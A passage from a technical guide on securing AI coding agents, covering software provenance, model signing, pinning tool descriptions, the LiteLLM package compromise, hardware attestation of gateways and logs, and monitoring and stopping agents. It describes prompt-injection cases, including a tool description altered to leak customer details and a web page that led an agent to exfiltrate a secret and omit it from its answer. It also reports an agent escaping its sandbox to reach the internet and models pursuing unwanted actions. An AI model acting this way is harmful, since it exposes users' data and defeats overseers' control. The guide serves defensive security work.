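If an attacker takes over that identity, Fulcio will issue a genuine certificate for it. The signature then appears in the public log, where the real owner can find it, but Sigstore's *Security model* states that misbehavior may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the logs. The software company should run a monitor that raises an alarm when its identity appears without a matching release. The public log also reveals the email address or workflow behind each signature, so for internal software the company can run its own copies of the services.

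### One image from source code to the cluster

Suppose the company writes its own ticket tool server and is releasing version 3.4. An engineer proposes the change, a colleague reviews it, and the repository accepts it into the main branch. A hosted build platform that meets Build L3 fetches that exact version, installs the packages in the lock file and produces an image. The platform then computes the image's digest, writes the provenance as an in-toto statement and signs it through Sigstore. The company's registry stores the image and the provenance together.

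To deploy the image, an engineer sends the Kubernetes API server a request that names the image by its digest. Before the API server creates the pod, it passes the request to an admission check, which can reject it. For the tool server, the check compares the provenance with a policy:

| What the check examines | Expected value | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, certificate and log entry | Valid, from the build workflow's identity | An image from an engineer's laptop |
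| Artifact in the statement | Same digest as in the request | Genuine provenance copied from another image |
| Builder | The hosted platform, trusted up to L3 | The right code, built on an unapproved machine |
| Source repository and branch | The tool server's repository, main branch | A build from someone's modified copy |
| Build parameters | None | A build with an extra option, such as one that turns off authentication |

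If the check in any row fails, no pod starts. The order of the rows and most of the fields come from SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, which also advises rejecting any build parameter the checker doesn't recognize. This is stricter than in-toto's general rule that programs ignore unknown fields, so a checker written only for in-toto could accept an unexpected parameter.

The company may not know what values to expect for software from outside. SLSA suggests three ways to set them. The company can accept the first version as it is and investigate when the provenance of a later version differs, which is easy but relies on the first version being genuine. It can also get the values from the publisher over an authenticated channel, or read them from the source repository if the package's name identifies that repository.

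SLSA recommends that registries check provenance when they receive a package, because this protects all their users. But a registry's check can't detect a compromise of the registry itself, so the company should repeat the check.

The admission check should fail closed, like the gateway. If the check runs as a pod in the same cluster, the company has to exempt that pod from the check. Otherwise, the cluster could not restart the pod after an outage, because the check that has to approve it would not be running. Only a few administrators should be able to change the exempted part of the cluster.

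An admission check runs once, when the pod starts. If the company withdraws its approval of version 3.4 on Friday, a copy that started on Monday keeps running until someone stops it. The check also doesn't cover packages that the coding agent later installs in its sandbox, so the mirror has to verify those.

Provenance also fills a gap left by SPIFFE identities, which establish which program is running but not who built it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) raises this problem for agent cards, the documents agents use to describe themselves to other agents. A card can arrive unaltered and still come from an untrustworthy build.

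### One signature for many model files

A large model usually consists of dozens of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF's format avoids this by signing all the model's files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its hash and has a single signature over the list. The signature is stored in a separate file next to the model, so signing doesn't change the model's files. A developer can sign through Sigstore or with an ordinary key or certificate.

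Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) verifies a model by checking the signature on the manifest, hashing the files again and comparing the hashes with those in the manifest. Hashing requires reading every byte, so a 140 GB model takes 140 seconds at 1 GB per second, a delay that recurs if every new copy of the model server repeats the check. The company could instead verify the model once, while copying it to storage that the model servers can only read. Read-only storage also prevents anyone from swapping a file between the check and when the server loads it.

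Some model formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so an altered model can be dangerous before it answers any prompts. DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, says that models are almost never signed and verified, but gives no figures. It describes a remedy that uses existing tools. The build pipeline signs the model, a component called the Model Validation Operator verifies it when a pod starts, and a cluster policy blocks pods that use unsigned models. NVIDIA reports that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog.

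A valid signature doesn't show whether the training data contained something that makes the model misbehave when given a particular phrase. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let the format include details such as training data sources, which would give a reviewer more information. If an outside provider runs the model, the company has no files to hash. It can request a specific version by name, but must rely on the provider to supply it.

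### When a tool's description changes

The agent's model uses each tool's description to decide when and how to call the tool. A tool server can provide a harmless description for approval and later replace it with a malicious one. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes an attacker who controls a tool server and can change its descriptions or replies at any time.

The gateway can apply a pinned hash here too:

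1. A reviewer reads the name, description and argument format of every tool the server offers.
2. The gateway converts each entry to a standard form, as with log records, and stores its hash with the server's identity.
3. Whenever the server sends its list of tools, the gateway computes the hashes again.
4. It passes matching tools to the agent and withholds any that are new or changed. The reviewer gets the old and new text side by side.

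Suppose an update to the description of `post_comment` adds an instruction to include the customer's contact details in every comment. The hash no longer matches, so the agent never sees the instruction. The agent also can't post comments until someone has reviewed the change, and that delay may be excessive when an update only corrects a spelling mistake. The gateway could keep serving the approved description during the review if the argument format hasn't changed.

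The hash covers only the tool's description, not the code behind it. A remote `post_comment` tool could start sending a copy of every comment to a stranger, or put instructions to the agent in its replies, with no change to its description. If the company runs the tool server itself, pinning the server's image mostly solves this problem, because the code can't change without a new digest. If a third party runs the server, no advance check can guarantee how it will behave later. The company could regularly send test requests with known answers, but a malicious server might detect them and behave normally. The company therefore has to limit the damage by giving the server only narrow credentials and no data it doesn't need.

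### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use language models from many providers. Agent frameworks and MCP servers also include it as a Python library. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys from the machines that installed them and sent the data to an outside server.

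LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build pipeline. PyPI also reports that a compromised Trivy dependency exposed an access token. The first weak point was therefore a security tool, and it led to a product that many companies use as their sanctioned path to models. A gateway that also brokers credentials is about the worst place for such malware, because it holds all the secrets.

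LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual rate of about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute. From this, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version without pinning one. The number of downloads isn't the number of victims, since automated builds may install a package many times a day.

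Users of the project's official container image were not affected, because its build pinned its dependencies. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the maintainers found no sign of compromise in earlier releases, and an outside firm reviewed that finding.

| Measure | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Blocks both versions, unless someone updated the lock file during those hours |
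| Publisher's signature | Little, if the attacker could also reach the signing key |
| Provenance check | Blocks both versions, but only if the project already published provenance |
| One-day wait before using new releases | Blocks both versions |
| Default deny on the gateway's own egress | The malware runs but can't send secrets straight to its server |

Early evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed the project's build pipeline and uploaded the packages directly, a clear mismatch that a provenance check could have detected. Since the attack, LiteLLM has adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which lets the build platform publish with a short-lived token instead of a stored one and enables signed statements of where a release came from. The project also released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments, and it now signs its container images.

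The egress row is easy to miss because operators who write strict rules for the agent may still let the gateway contact anything, since its job is to reach the outside. The surrounding network should enforce the gateway's allowlist, as with the package mirror. Attackers could still steal data through a permitted service, so companies that installed either version had to replace every credential on the affected machines, as LiteLLM advised.

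### Finding the affected systems

After the attack, each company had to find out where it had installed LiteLLM, which was difficult where another package had installed it as a dependency. LiteLLM published scripts that searched the records of automated builds for the two versions. A company with a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) for each deployment could have searched the SBOMs instead.

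An SBOM gives the version of each component and often its hash. SLSA compares it to the list of ingredients on packaged food. An equivalent for AI would also list the training datasets and the base model, as ralphbean describes in a GitHub discussion of model signing. If someone later found poisoned examples in one of those datasets, the company could look up which of its models had used it. The discussion leaves open whether a model's signature should also cover the hash of its bill of materials. Covering it would prevent anyone from swapping the list, but the developer would have to sign the model again after every correction to the list.

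A software bill of materials (SBOM) does not by itself verify the software it lists. On the morning of the attack, an accurate SBOM for an affected machine would have listed "litellm 1.82.8", and nothing in that entry would have looked wrong. A presentation at KubeCon India also warns that attackers can forge SBOMs and that SBOMs from different companies can leave blind spots. It recommends signing the SBOM as an in-toto statement tied to one build, and generating it with Witness, a tool that watches the programs and files the build uses. An SBOM made this way is more likely to include a component that a script downloaded during the build.

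The list also has to cover libraries the agent installs after the build, while it is working. The SBOM for the sandbox image doesn't include these, but the package mirror's log shows which sandbox downloaded which file. The company should keep both the SBOM and the log for as long as it keeps the agent's other records.

### How long to wait before updating

Most malicious releases of popular packages depend on being installed quickly. In a related attack, two malicious versions of another package, telnyx, stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks. PyPI calls such a delay a dependency cooldown and uses three days in its examples. At the time, uv, a common installer, already supported delays set as a length of time, and PyPI expected pip, the standard installer, to support them in version 26.1.

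A cooldown works only if somebody discovers the malware in the meantime. In the LiteLLM case, 13 reports from users led to the quarantine. If everyone waited, the registry would depend more on researchers who scan new releases. Malware that stays inactive for a month would also outlast any reasonable delay.

Waiting also creates risk when a release fixes a vulnerability. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the announcement, and each day of delay gives them more time to exploit it in the old version. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

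That exception needs a safeguard, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token could describe malware as an urgent fix. The company should allow the exception only when an independent vulnerability database lists the flaw and names the fixed version, and when the release's provenance matches that of earlier releases. An engineer can then test the release for a few hours in a copy of the deployment that has dummy credentials and the usual egress rules. For the gateway, this test is worth doing even when time is short.

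The package mirror is the best place to enforce all of this. The coding agent may try to install a library that isn't in any lock file and get the name slightly wrong. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and some of the malicious ones imitate the names of popular packages. SLSA does not directly address this threat, because a malicious package with a misleading name can have valid provenance. A mirror that offers only approved packages, each past its cooldown or covered by a reviewed exception, makes the mistake harmless.

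A mirror also keeps its own copies, which protects the company if a publisher withdraws a package. But if PyPI quarantines a release as suspected malware, a mirror that has already downloaded it will keep offering it to agents until someone deletes it. The mirror should check the registry's list of withdrawn releases every few minutes, block any match immediately, and report which sandboxes have installed it.

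## Proving to an outsider what is running

The admission check runs on the company's own machines, so it shows the company what it has deployed, but everyone else has to take the company's word for it. Suppose an insurer covers damage by the coding agent on condition that the gateway enforces policy 42. The company hands over the policy, the provenance of the gateway's image, and a log whose head carries valid witness signatures. This evidence would look the same if an administrator had installed a modified gateway that let some requests through unrecorded.

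Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature on a log record shows which key signed it but not what software was using the key, and every field in the record comes from that software. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system that authorizes agents' tool calls and keeps signed evidence of them, similarly acknowledges that users have to trust the operating system, the CATP program and whoever keeps the signing key, unless some outside mechanism protects these.

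Remote attestation can give an outsider evidence of what a machine is running. The processor or a security chip signs a statement of what the machine has loaded, using a key that the machine's administrators can't read.

### Roles and steps

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an IETF document on the architecture of remote attestation, divide the work into roles:

| Role | Task | In the example |
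|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own software | The machine running the gateway |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values | An auditor's program |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The insurer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The gateway's developers |

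One party can hold several roles, so the insurer could run the verifier itself. The company should not run it, because the insurer would then be relying on the company's word again.

An attestation goes through these steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. The firmware measures the operating system, for example, and the operating system measures the gateway.
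2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurements match the expected values.
5. The relying party acts on the result. It might accept the gateway's log, or release a key that the gateway needs to decrypt customer data.

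Many machines record measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but can't set to a chosen value. For each new measurement m, the chip replaces a register's content r with H(r ‖ m), much as a hash chain adds a new entry. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A modified gateway can't erase its own measurement, because the operating system recorded it before the gateway started.

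The nonce prevents the company from replaying an old report from when it still ran the approved gateway. But it shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may date from the machine's last start, months earlier.

### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine stops an administrator of the host from reading the gateway's memory and copying its log-signing key, which a TPM does not. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host. AMD and Intel processors offer this, and some NVIDIA graphics processors extend the protection to the model. The processor also measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the attestation report.

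A program in a confidential virtual machine runs in protected memory, but it can still send data over the network or write it to an unprotected disk (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*). So the outsider has to know both which program was measured and what that program does.

### Omega

Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, combines attestation with rules for the agent and a log of its actions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes it as one of the more complete designs for attested trust between agents. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, which is divided into three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine and the log run at the middle one, and the agents run at the lowest, along with the language model, which uses a protected graphics processor. Agents have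 no direct network access and can contact anything outside only through the middle level.

The policy engine checks every message to a tool or another agent. Rules can name the permitted servers, functions and arguments, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval. For the coding agent, a rule might allow one comment per ticket. Omega translates these rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing open-source engine, which evaluates them outside the agent's reach. The append-only log records each agent's start, end and calls, along with the engine's decisions, and the user receives the relevant entries with the result.

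Measuring a large model for every request would be slow, so Omega measures the platform, the model and the agent once and keeps the values. For each later task, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored values in a new report. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols, to prove that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof covers a formal model of the protocol, not Omega's code, and assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

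The test server had two 96-core AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100. Bodea and colleagues measured speed by running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per agent turn, compared with ordinary containers | 36% longer |
| Compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer |
| Compared with a confidential virtual machine for each agent | 5% to 20% shorter |
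| Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting the input and output of one task | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | 39.8 milliseconds |

The times per turn exclude measurement, so attestation would add about 25 seconds to a first request and about 0.2 seconds to later ones. The paper's claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments is generous, given the 36% gap with containers.

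In a separate test of five types of attack, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, although blocking one type depended on the user refusing to approve the action. The policies were tailored to these attacks, so the test shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that an operator would have thought to write them. The task also sometimes failed even when the attack was blocked. The best of three models made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, but in only 81% under attack with the policy on.

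A more serious gap is that the prototype lacked the separation into privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues also evaluated it without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's time. The slowdown is probably small, but nobody has yet tested the barrier that is supposed to keep the agent away from the policy engine.

Omega also excludes physical attacks, denial of service, and side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces. Once a component has passed the check, Omega assumes that it behaves as its measurement implies and doesn't defend against a later compromise.

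### Tying the log key to the gateway

Attestation reports have a small field for data supplied by the software. Omega puts the user's nonce there, along with hashes of the graphics processor's report and of the key for an encrypted connection. The software company's gateway can use the same field to tie its log key to its program and policy:

1. At startup, the gateway generates a log-signing key pair in its protected memory. The private key never leaves that memory.
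2. The auditor sends a nonce.
3. The gateway computes d = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ H(policy)) and asks the processor for a report that includes d.
4. The auditor checks the report, recomputes d from the nonce, the public key and the text of policy 42, and stores the public key.

The gateway computes d itself, so a dishonest gateway could put in the hash of a policy that it doesn't enforce. The measurement rules this out, because it shows that the program is the approved one, and the auditor can read in its source code that it hashes the policy it has loaded. When the auditor later receives a log head with a valid signature from this key, the evidence connects all three controls:

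| What the insurer wants to know | Evidence | Control it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Which program handled the requests? | The measurement matches the published build of the gateway | Supply chain verification |
| Which rules did it enforce? | The report covers the hash of policy 42 | Network containment |
| Did it write these entries? | The report covers the key that signed the log head | Tamper-evident logging |

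If the company changes the policy while the gateway is running, the gateway should log the new policy's hash before applying it. The auditor can then tell which rules applied to each later request without needing a new report for every change.

Sokolov tried a similar binding that used the hash of a single action record instead of a log key. The verifier accepted a genuine report and rejected a replayed report, a report with a different model measurement, and a report presented with a forged record. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, so it shows that the protocol works but provides no hardware guarantee.

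*Airlock* (2026) is closer to the company's arrangement. It runs the control software of NVIDIA's OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine and the agent in another. The first machine enforces the network and file policies and logs every connection and file access. Its ledger links these records to the machine's attestation and the policies in force. It also anchors them in an outside append-only ledger so that they survive if the machine is later compromised.

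### Two genuine logs

Attestation alone doesn't prevent a split view. The company could start two copies of the approved log store, send the agent's records to one and show the insurer the other. Both copies would pass every attestation check because they run the approved software.

CORDE, Shiina and colleagues' system, solves this by using the ledger's public key as its identity. The ledger generates the key inside its own confidential virtual machine, and each agent service has a fixed connection to one ledger. Before submitting any data, the user checks that the agent service reports the expected ledger key, and later accepts only records signed under that key. To let users detect missing records, the ledger numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number together with a nonce from the user. This removes the need for witnesses, provided the operator can't copy or roll back the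 ledger's protected state.

CORDE also blocks a user's data from being sent out until the ledger confirms an entry with the exact content, recipient and reason. In a demonstration, text on a web page led the agent to send a user's secret to an outside address and omit this from its answer. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user found the request in the ledger.

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with many calls to simulated services. Recording each call before making it raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so this increase reflects the recording and excludes any overhead from the protected hardware. All 13,402 tool requests that arrived at the simulated services matched an entry. The agent completed only 13.28% of the tasks with or without CORDE, and a more capable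 or faster model could change the 0.44% figure, so the absolute overhead of about 43 milliseconds per entry is a better guide.

### Flaws in the attested program

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it has bugs. If a flaw in the gateway lets the agent change the rules in memory, the measurement from startup still matches. The best safeguard is Anderson's old requirement that the program be small enough to examine completely. Shiina and colleagues supplement human review with a checker that searches an agent program and its libraries for ways to release data without recording it. The check took under eight minutes, but reviewers still have to examine the parts it treats as trusted.

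Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* how a developer can prove that a published safety filter ran while keeping the agent private. The measured program contains the filter and loads the agent afterward. They warn that the agent must not be able to run commands inside the protected environment, and suggest limiting it to prompt files that contain no executable code. A coding agent can't work under that limit, so there is good reason to keep its sandbox and the gateway in separate machines, as *Airlock* does.

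The same experiments show that a valid proof may provide little assurance of safety if the attested control is weak. One filter caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof that it ran would be equally valid when it missed the other 46%. Running in the protected environment made filtering and replies 25% to 38% slower and raised the server cost from $0.0104 to $0.192 per hour.

Another approach is to attest behavior as well as software. AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorized job. This could reveal a compromise after startup, but only if the compromised agent's actions violate those constraints.

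### Dependence on the hardware and its maker

According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a software-only weakness undermined attestation on one generation of AMD server processors, even when attestation reports showed updated firmware. The researchers disclosed the weakness to AMD. Verifiers can refuse reports from affected processors, but only after the weakness is public.

Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on current designs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, places these attacks outside the threat model, which assumes that whoever has the running machine won't tamper with it. That assumption is a problem for the insurer if the gateway is in the company's own server room, because the company is the party under suspicion and has physical access to the hardware that produces the evidence. Hosting the gateway with an independent cloud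 provider is safer, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure outsiders that a confidential virtual machine runs in a provider's data center. The proposal still assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its own hardware.

Anyone who relies on a report also has to trust the manufacturer to build honest chips, protect its root keys and write sound firmware. Sokolov concedes that attestation moves trust rather than removing the need for it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that recent policy work, including advice from national cybersecurity agencies, calls for open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols so that outsiders can verify more for themselves. The company can also keep its independent witnesses, whose signatures don't depend on the processor and so still protect the entries they cover if someone later breaks the hardware.

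### Measurements after an update

When the company installs a security fix in its gateway, the gateway's measurement changes, so a verifier with the old list of expected values will reject it. If the auditor adds the new value but leaves the old one, the company can return to the vulnerable version and still pass. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore counts an up-to-date list among the conditions for strong evidence. The developers should announce each new value before the release, with provenance that the auditor can check, and the auditor should set a date for removing the old one.

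The updated gateway also generates a new log key. The company can switch from the old key to the new one as it would in any planned replacement, but the auditor should also require a fresh report.

A machine's state can change between reports, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) limits how long an old result remains useful. It gives a caller a lease that expires, lists the policy versions it depends on, and works only with the caller's own key. The tool server checks all of this before each call, so it can refuse a lease issued under an outdated policy even if the lease hasn't expired.

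### Traffic outside the attested gateway

A report on the gateway covers only the requests that the gateway handles. The company could run a second copy of the agent on another machine with an open internet connection, and the attested gateway would still produce a flawless log, with no record of the second copy. *CATP* states a similar limit on its own guarantee, which covers only the tool calls that its adapters pass on.

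Attesting more of the deployment narrows the gap. In Omega's design, the attestation report also covers the software that blocks agents from accessing the network directly, so an outsider can check the gateway and confirm that the agents' traffic must go through it. The report still doesn't cover agents that run outside the attested deployment.

The services that agents connect to can help block or detect agents that bypass the gateway. If the ticket system accepts only credentials that a broker releases to an attested gateway, an agent on an unattested machine can't log in. The insurer can also compare the ticket system's own records with the gateway's log, as described earlier. Neither measure covers a website that accepts requests from anyone, so no report from the gateway can prove that the company has no other agents.

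## Using the records to detect and stop unwanted actions

Even a complete and genuine log stops nothing until a person or program reads it and acts. Suppose the company has allowed the coding agent to close tickets. The agent misreads a comment about duplicates and starts closing customers' open tickets, one every 10 seconds. Each request is within the agent's permissions, so the gateway allows and records them all, and the damage depends on how quickly someone stops the agent.

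### From a log entry to a stop

Four steps lie between the first wrong closure and the last:

1. Collection: the gateway's log entry reaches the monitor, a program that examines new entries.
2. Flagging: a rule or a model in the monitor marks the activity as suspicious.
3. Decision: a person or an automatic procedure decides to stop the agent.
4. Stop: the agent's requests no longer take effect.

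The exposure time is the sum of the four delays. At one request every 10 seconds, each minute of exposure costs six tickets.

| Delay | Stop works at once | Automatic stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Flagging | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decision | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Stop | 2 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Exposure time | 15 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Tickets closed | 90 | 900 |

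When the automatic stop fails, halving the flagging time would save only 12 of the 900 tickets. The company should therefore measure all four delays before it pays for a faster monitor.

How quickly an unwanted action is flagged depends partly on the rule. A rule against more than 20 ticket closures in 10 minutes triggers at the 21st, 200 seconds after the first. A lower limit would trigger sooner, but would also flag closures when an employee had asked the agent to clear out old tickets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using rules or baselines of normal behavior to trigger alerts or pauses, and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. This comparison usually requires a language model because the stated intentions are free text. As with the semantic check at the gateway, a malicious ticket could mislead the model, so the model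 should be able to raise an alert but not cancel one raised by a fixed rule.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A company that rents its model from a provider can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can use similar stages by checking the gateway's log with simple rules and passing suspicious entries to a model that uses more compute.

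OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary is at stake, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Both times are targets rather than measurements, and an agent working at the example's rate could send 360 requests in that hour. Pausing when the teams are unsure is still a good default.

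Reviewing an agent's work only after it finishes is much slower. In March 2026, an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. If a session lasts two hours, an action in its first minute might not be reviewed for nearly 150 minutes. A review after the session can find damage and prevent a repeat, but it's too late to interrupt it.

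The company could let the rule pause the ticket agent automatically, which would remove the eight-minute decision and reduce the exposure to seven minutes and 42 tickets. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A mistaken pause does little harm when an agent is fixing bugs, and a person can lift it. If the interruption could do harm, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a database, a person should decide first. A rate limit reduces the damage without any detection. If the gateway allowed one closure per minute, the agent could close at most 15 tickets in 15 minutes.

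### What each means of stopping leaves running

Suppose the ticket tool server queues closures and has 40 waiting when the on-call engineer decides to stop the agent. Cutting off the agent's network access wouldn't prevent those 40 closures, because the server has already accepted them.

| Means of stopping | What it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the gateway to the agent | New requests on the sanctioned path | The agent's code, jobs that services have accepted, any bypass |
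| Revoking credentials | New logins, including those with a copied token | Open sessions, tokens that services accept until they expire, access that needs no credential |
| Freezing queues | Jobs that a service has accepted but not started | The agent itself, jobs at outside services |
| Ending the sandbox | The agent's code and the programs it started there | Accepted jobs, copied tokens, other agents that it has given work to |

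To stop the agent, the engineer must close the gateway to that agent alone, freeze the tool server's queue, revoke the agent's credentials and end its sandbox, in that order. Closing the gateway comes first because it is quick, easy to reverse and leaves the evidence in place. The gateway must also cut connections that are already open. The engineer has to revoke the credentials both at the broker and at the services that issued them. Before ending the sandbox, the engineer should copy its memory and disk, which may hold the only trace of what the agent was doing between requests. In Kubernetes, a controller may start a new pod to replace the one that ended, so the engineer has to stop the controller as well.

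METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, followed a similar sequence after attackers stole one of its API keys, although no agent had misbehaved (METR, 2026). Staff noticed a large increase in model usage, established that it didn't come from an evaluation, and traced it to a researcher's personal cloud machine. They revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its contents, and replaced every credential on it. An outside consultant then checked the findings and made its own assessment of the compromise.

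Stopping an agent doesn't undo its actions. According to ASD, the assistant in the gym-booking case couldn't reverse the change to the waiting list. The software company can use the request numbers in the log to reopen the 90 tickets, but it can't recall the emails that told 90 customers their problem was solved. When an action can't be undone, requiring approval beforehand is more useful than being able to stop the agent quickly.

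### Practicing the stop

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that, in a September 2026 training incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and a manual stop took more than two hours. At the example's rate, an agent would affect 18 tickets in three minutes and 720 in two hours. A company that tracks only how fast its staff acknowledge alerts would rate such a response as excellent despite the slow manual stop.

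Regular drills can help the company find a broken stop mechanism before an emergency. The company can run a test agent on the same template as the real ones, give it a project full of invented tickets to close at the usual rate, and then issue the stop command. The drill ends when the last closure reaches the ticket system, because queued jobs may continue after the stop command reports success.

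Some drills should begin with the automatic stop switched off, so that the person on call must find the right agent and stop it by hand. These drills should also take place at night and on weekends, without the engineer who built the system. If the person on call needs a manager's approval or a password that only a colleague knows, the drill will show how many minutes that adds. The six agencies advise organizations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

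### Which agents the monitor covers

Even a fast monitor can't catch an agent's unwanted actions if it doesn't receive the agent's records. Before the July incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the highest risks, but not every training run or other use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

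The software company needs a coverage inventory to find such gaps, with a line for each agent, including test copies and agents that contractors run. Each line should list the records the monitor receives, the rules it applies, the person who gets the alerts, the way to stop the agent and the date of the last successful drill. A blank field is a gap that someone has to close or accept in writing.

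People forget to update inventories, so the company should compare its agent inventory every day with lists that don't depend on anyone's memory. Kubernetes can list the running pods, the broker can list the identities that have requested credentials, and the model provider's bill shows which accounts are in use. An agent that appears in one of these lists but not in the inventory is running without supervision. To check that the monitor still works for the agents in the inventory, the company can run a harmless test event for each one, such as an attempt to close an invented ticket with a forbidden label.

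OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. A small company can lower the cost by applying fixed rules to every request and sending only a fraction of requests to a monitoring model.

A monitor that covers an agent may still fail to recognize the agent's unwanted actions. One way to test this is to replay old incidents, as OpenAI did with a small set of internal cases in which a model had pursued unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That is encouraging, but the company graded its own misses, and a monitor built after an incident should do well on that incident. New kinds of failure are a harder test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes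 failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

### Too many alerts for too few reviewers

Suppose the company's agents produce 50 log entries per second, or 4.32 million a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one entry in 10,000, reviewers get 432 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these take 36 hours to review, a full day's work for four to five people. If two real problems also occur that day, fewer than one alert in 200 is real, and tired reviewers will start dismissing alerts without reading them.

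Grouping related actions into one case is usually a better start than raising the threshold, which reduces the work but lets more real problems through. The 90 ticket closures should produce one case with 90 entries, so a reviewer can judge them together. The monitor described by IT Brief UK also assigns each case a category and a severity level, so that the most serious go to people first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritizing high-risk incidents, including those in which an agent triggered a guardrail or a human reviewer refused an action.

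The number of false alarms also limits what the company can automate. If each of the 432 false alarms paused an agent for 10 minutes, the company would lose 72 hours of agent time a day, and someone would soon turn off the automatic pause. The company should reserve it for rules that rarely cause false alarms, such as the limit on ticket closures or the rule against trying to reach the cloud metadata address. Reviewers should also read a small random sample of sessions that the monitor did not flag, because they cannot tell from the number of alerts what the monitor missed.

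An alert can also fail after someone has read it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed early signs in late May, but their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for the first response in July. A shared case file, searchable by service and type of behavior, could help the next person on call connect such observations.

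### The privacy of people in the log

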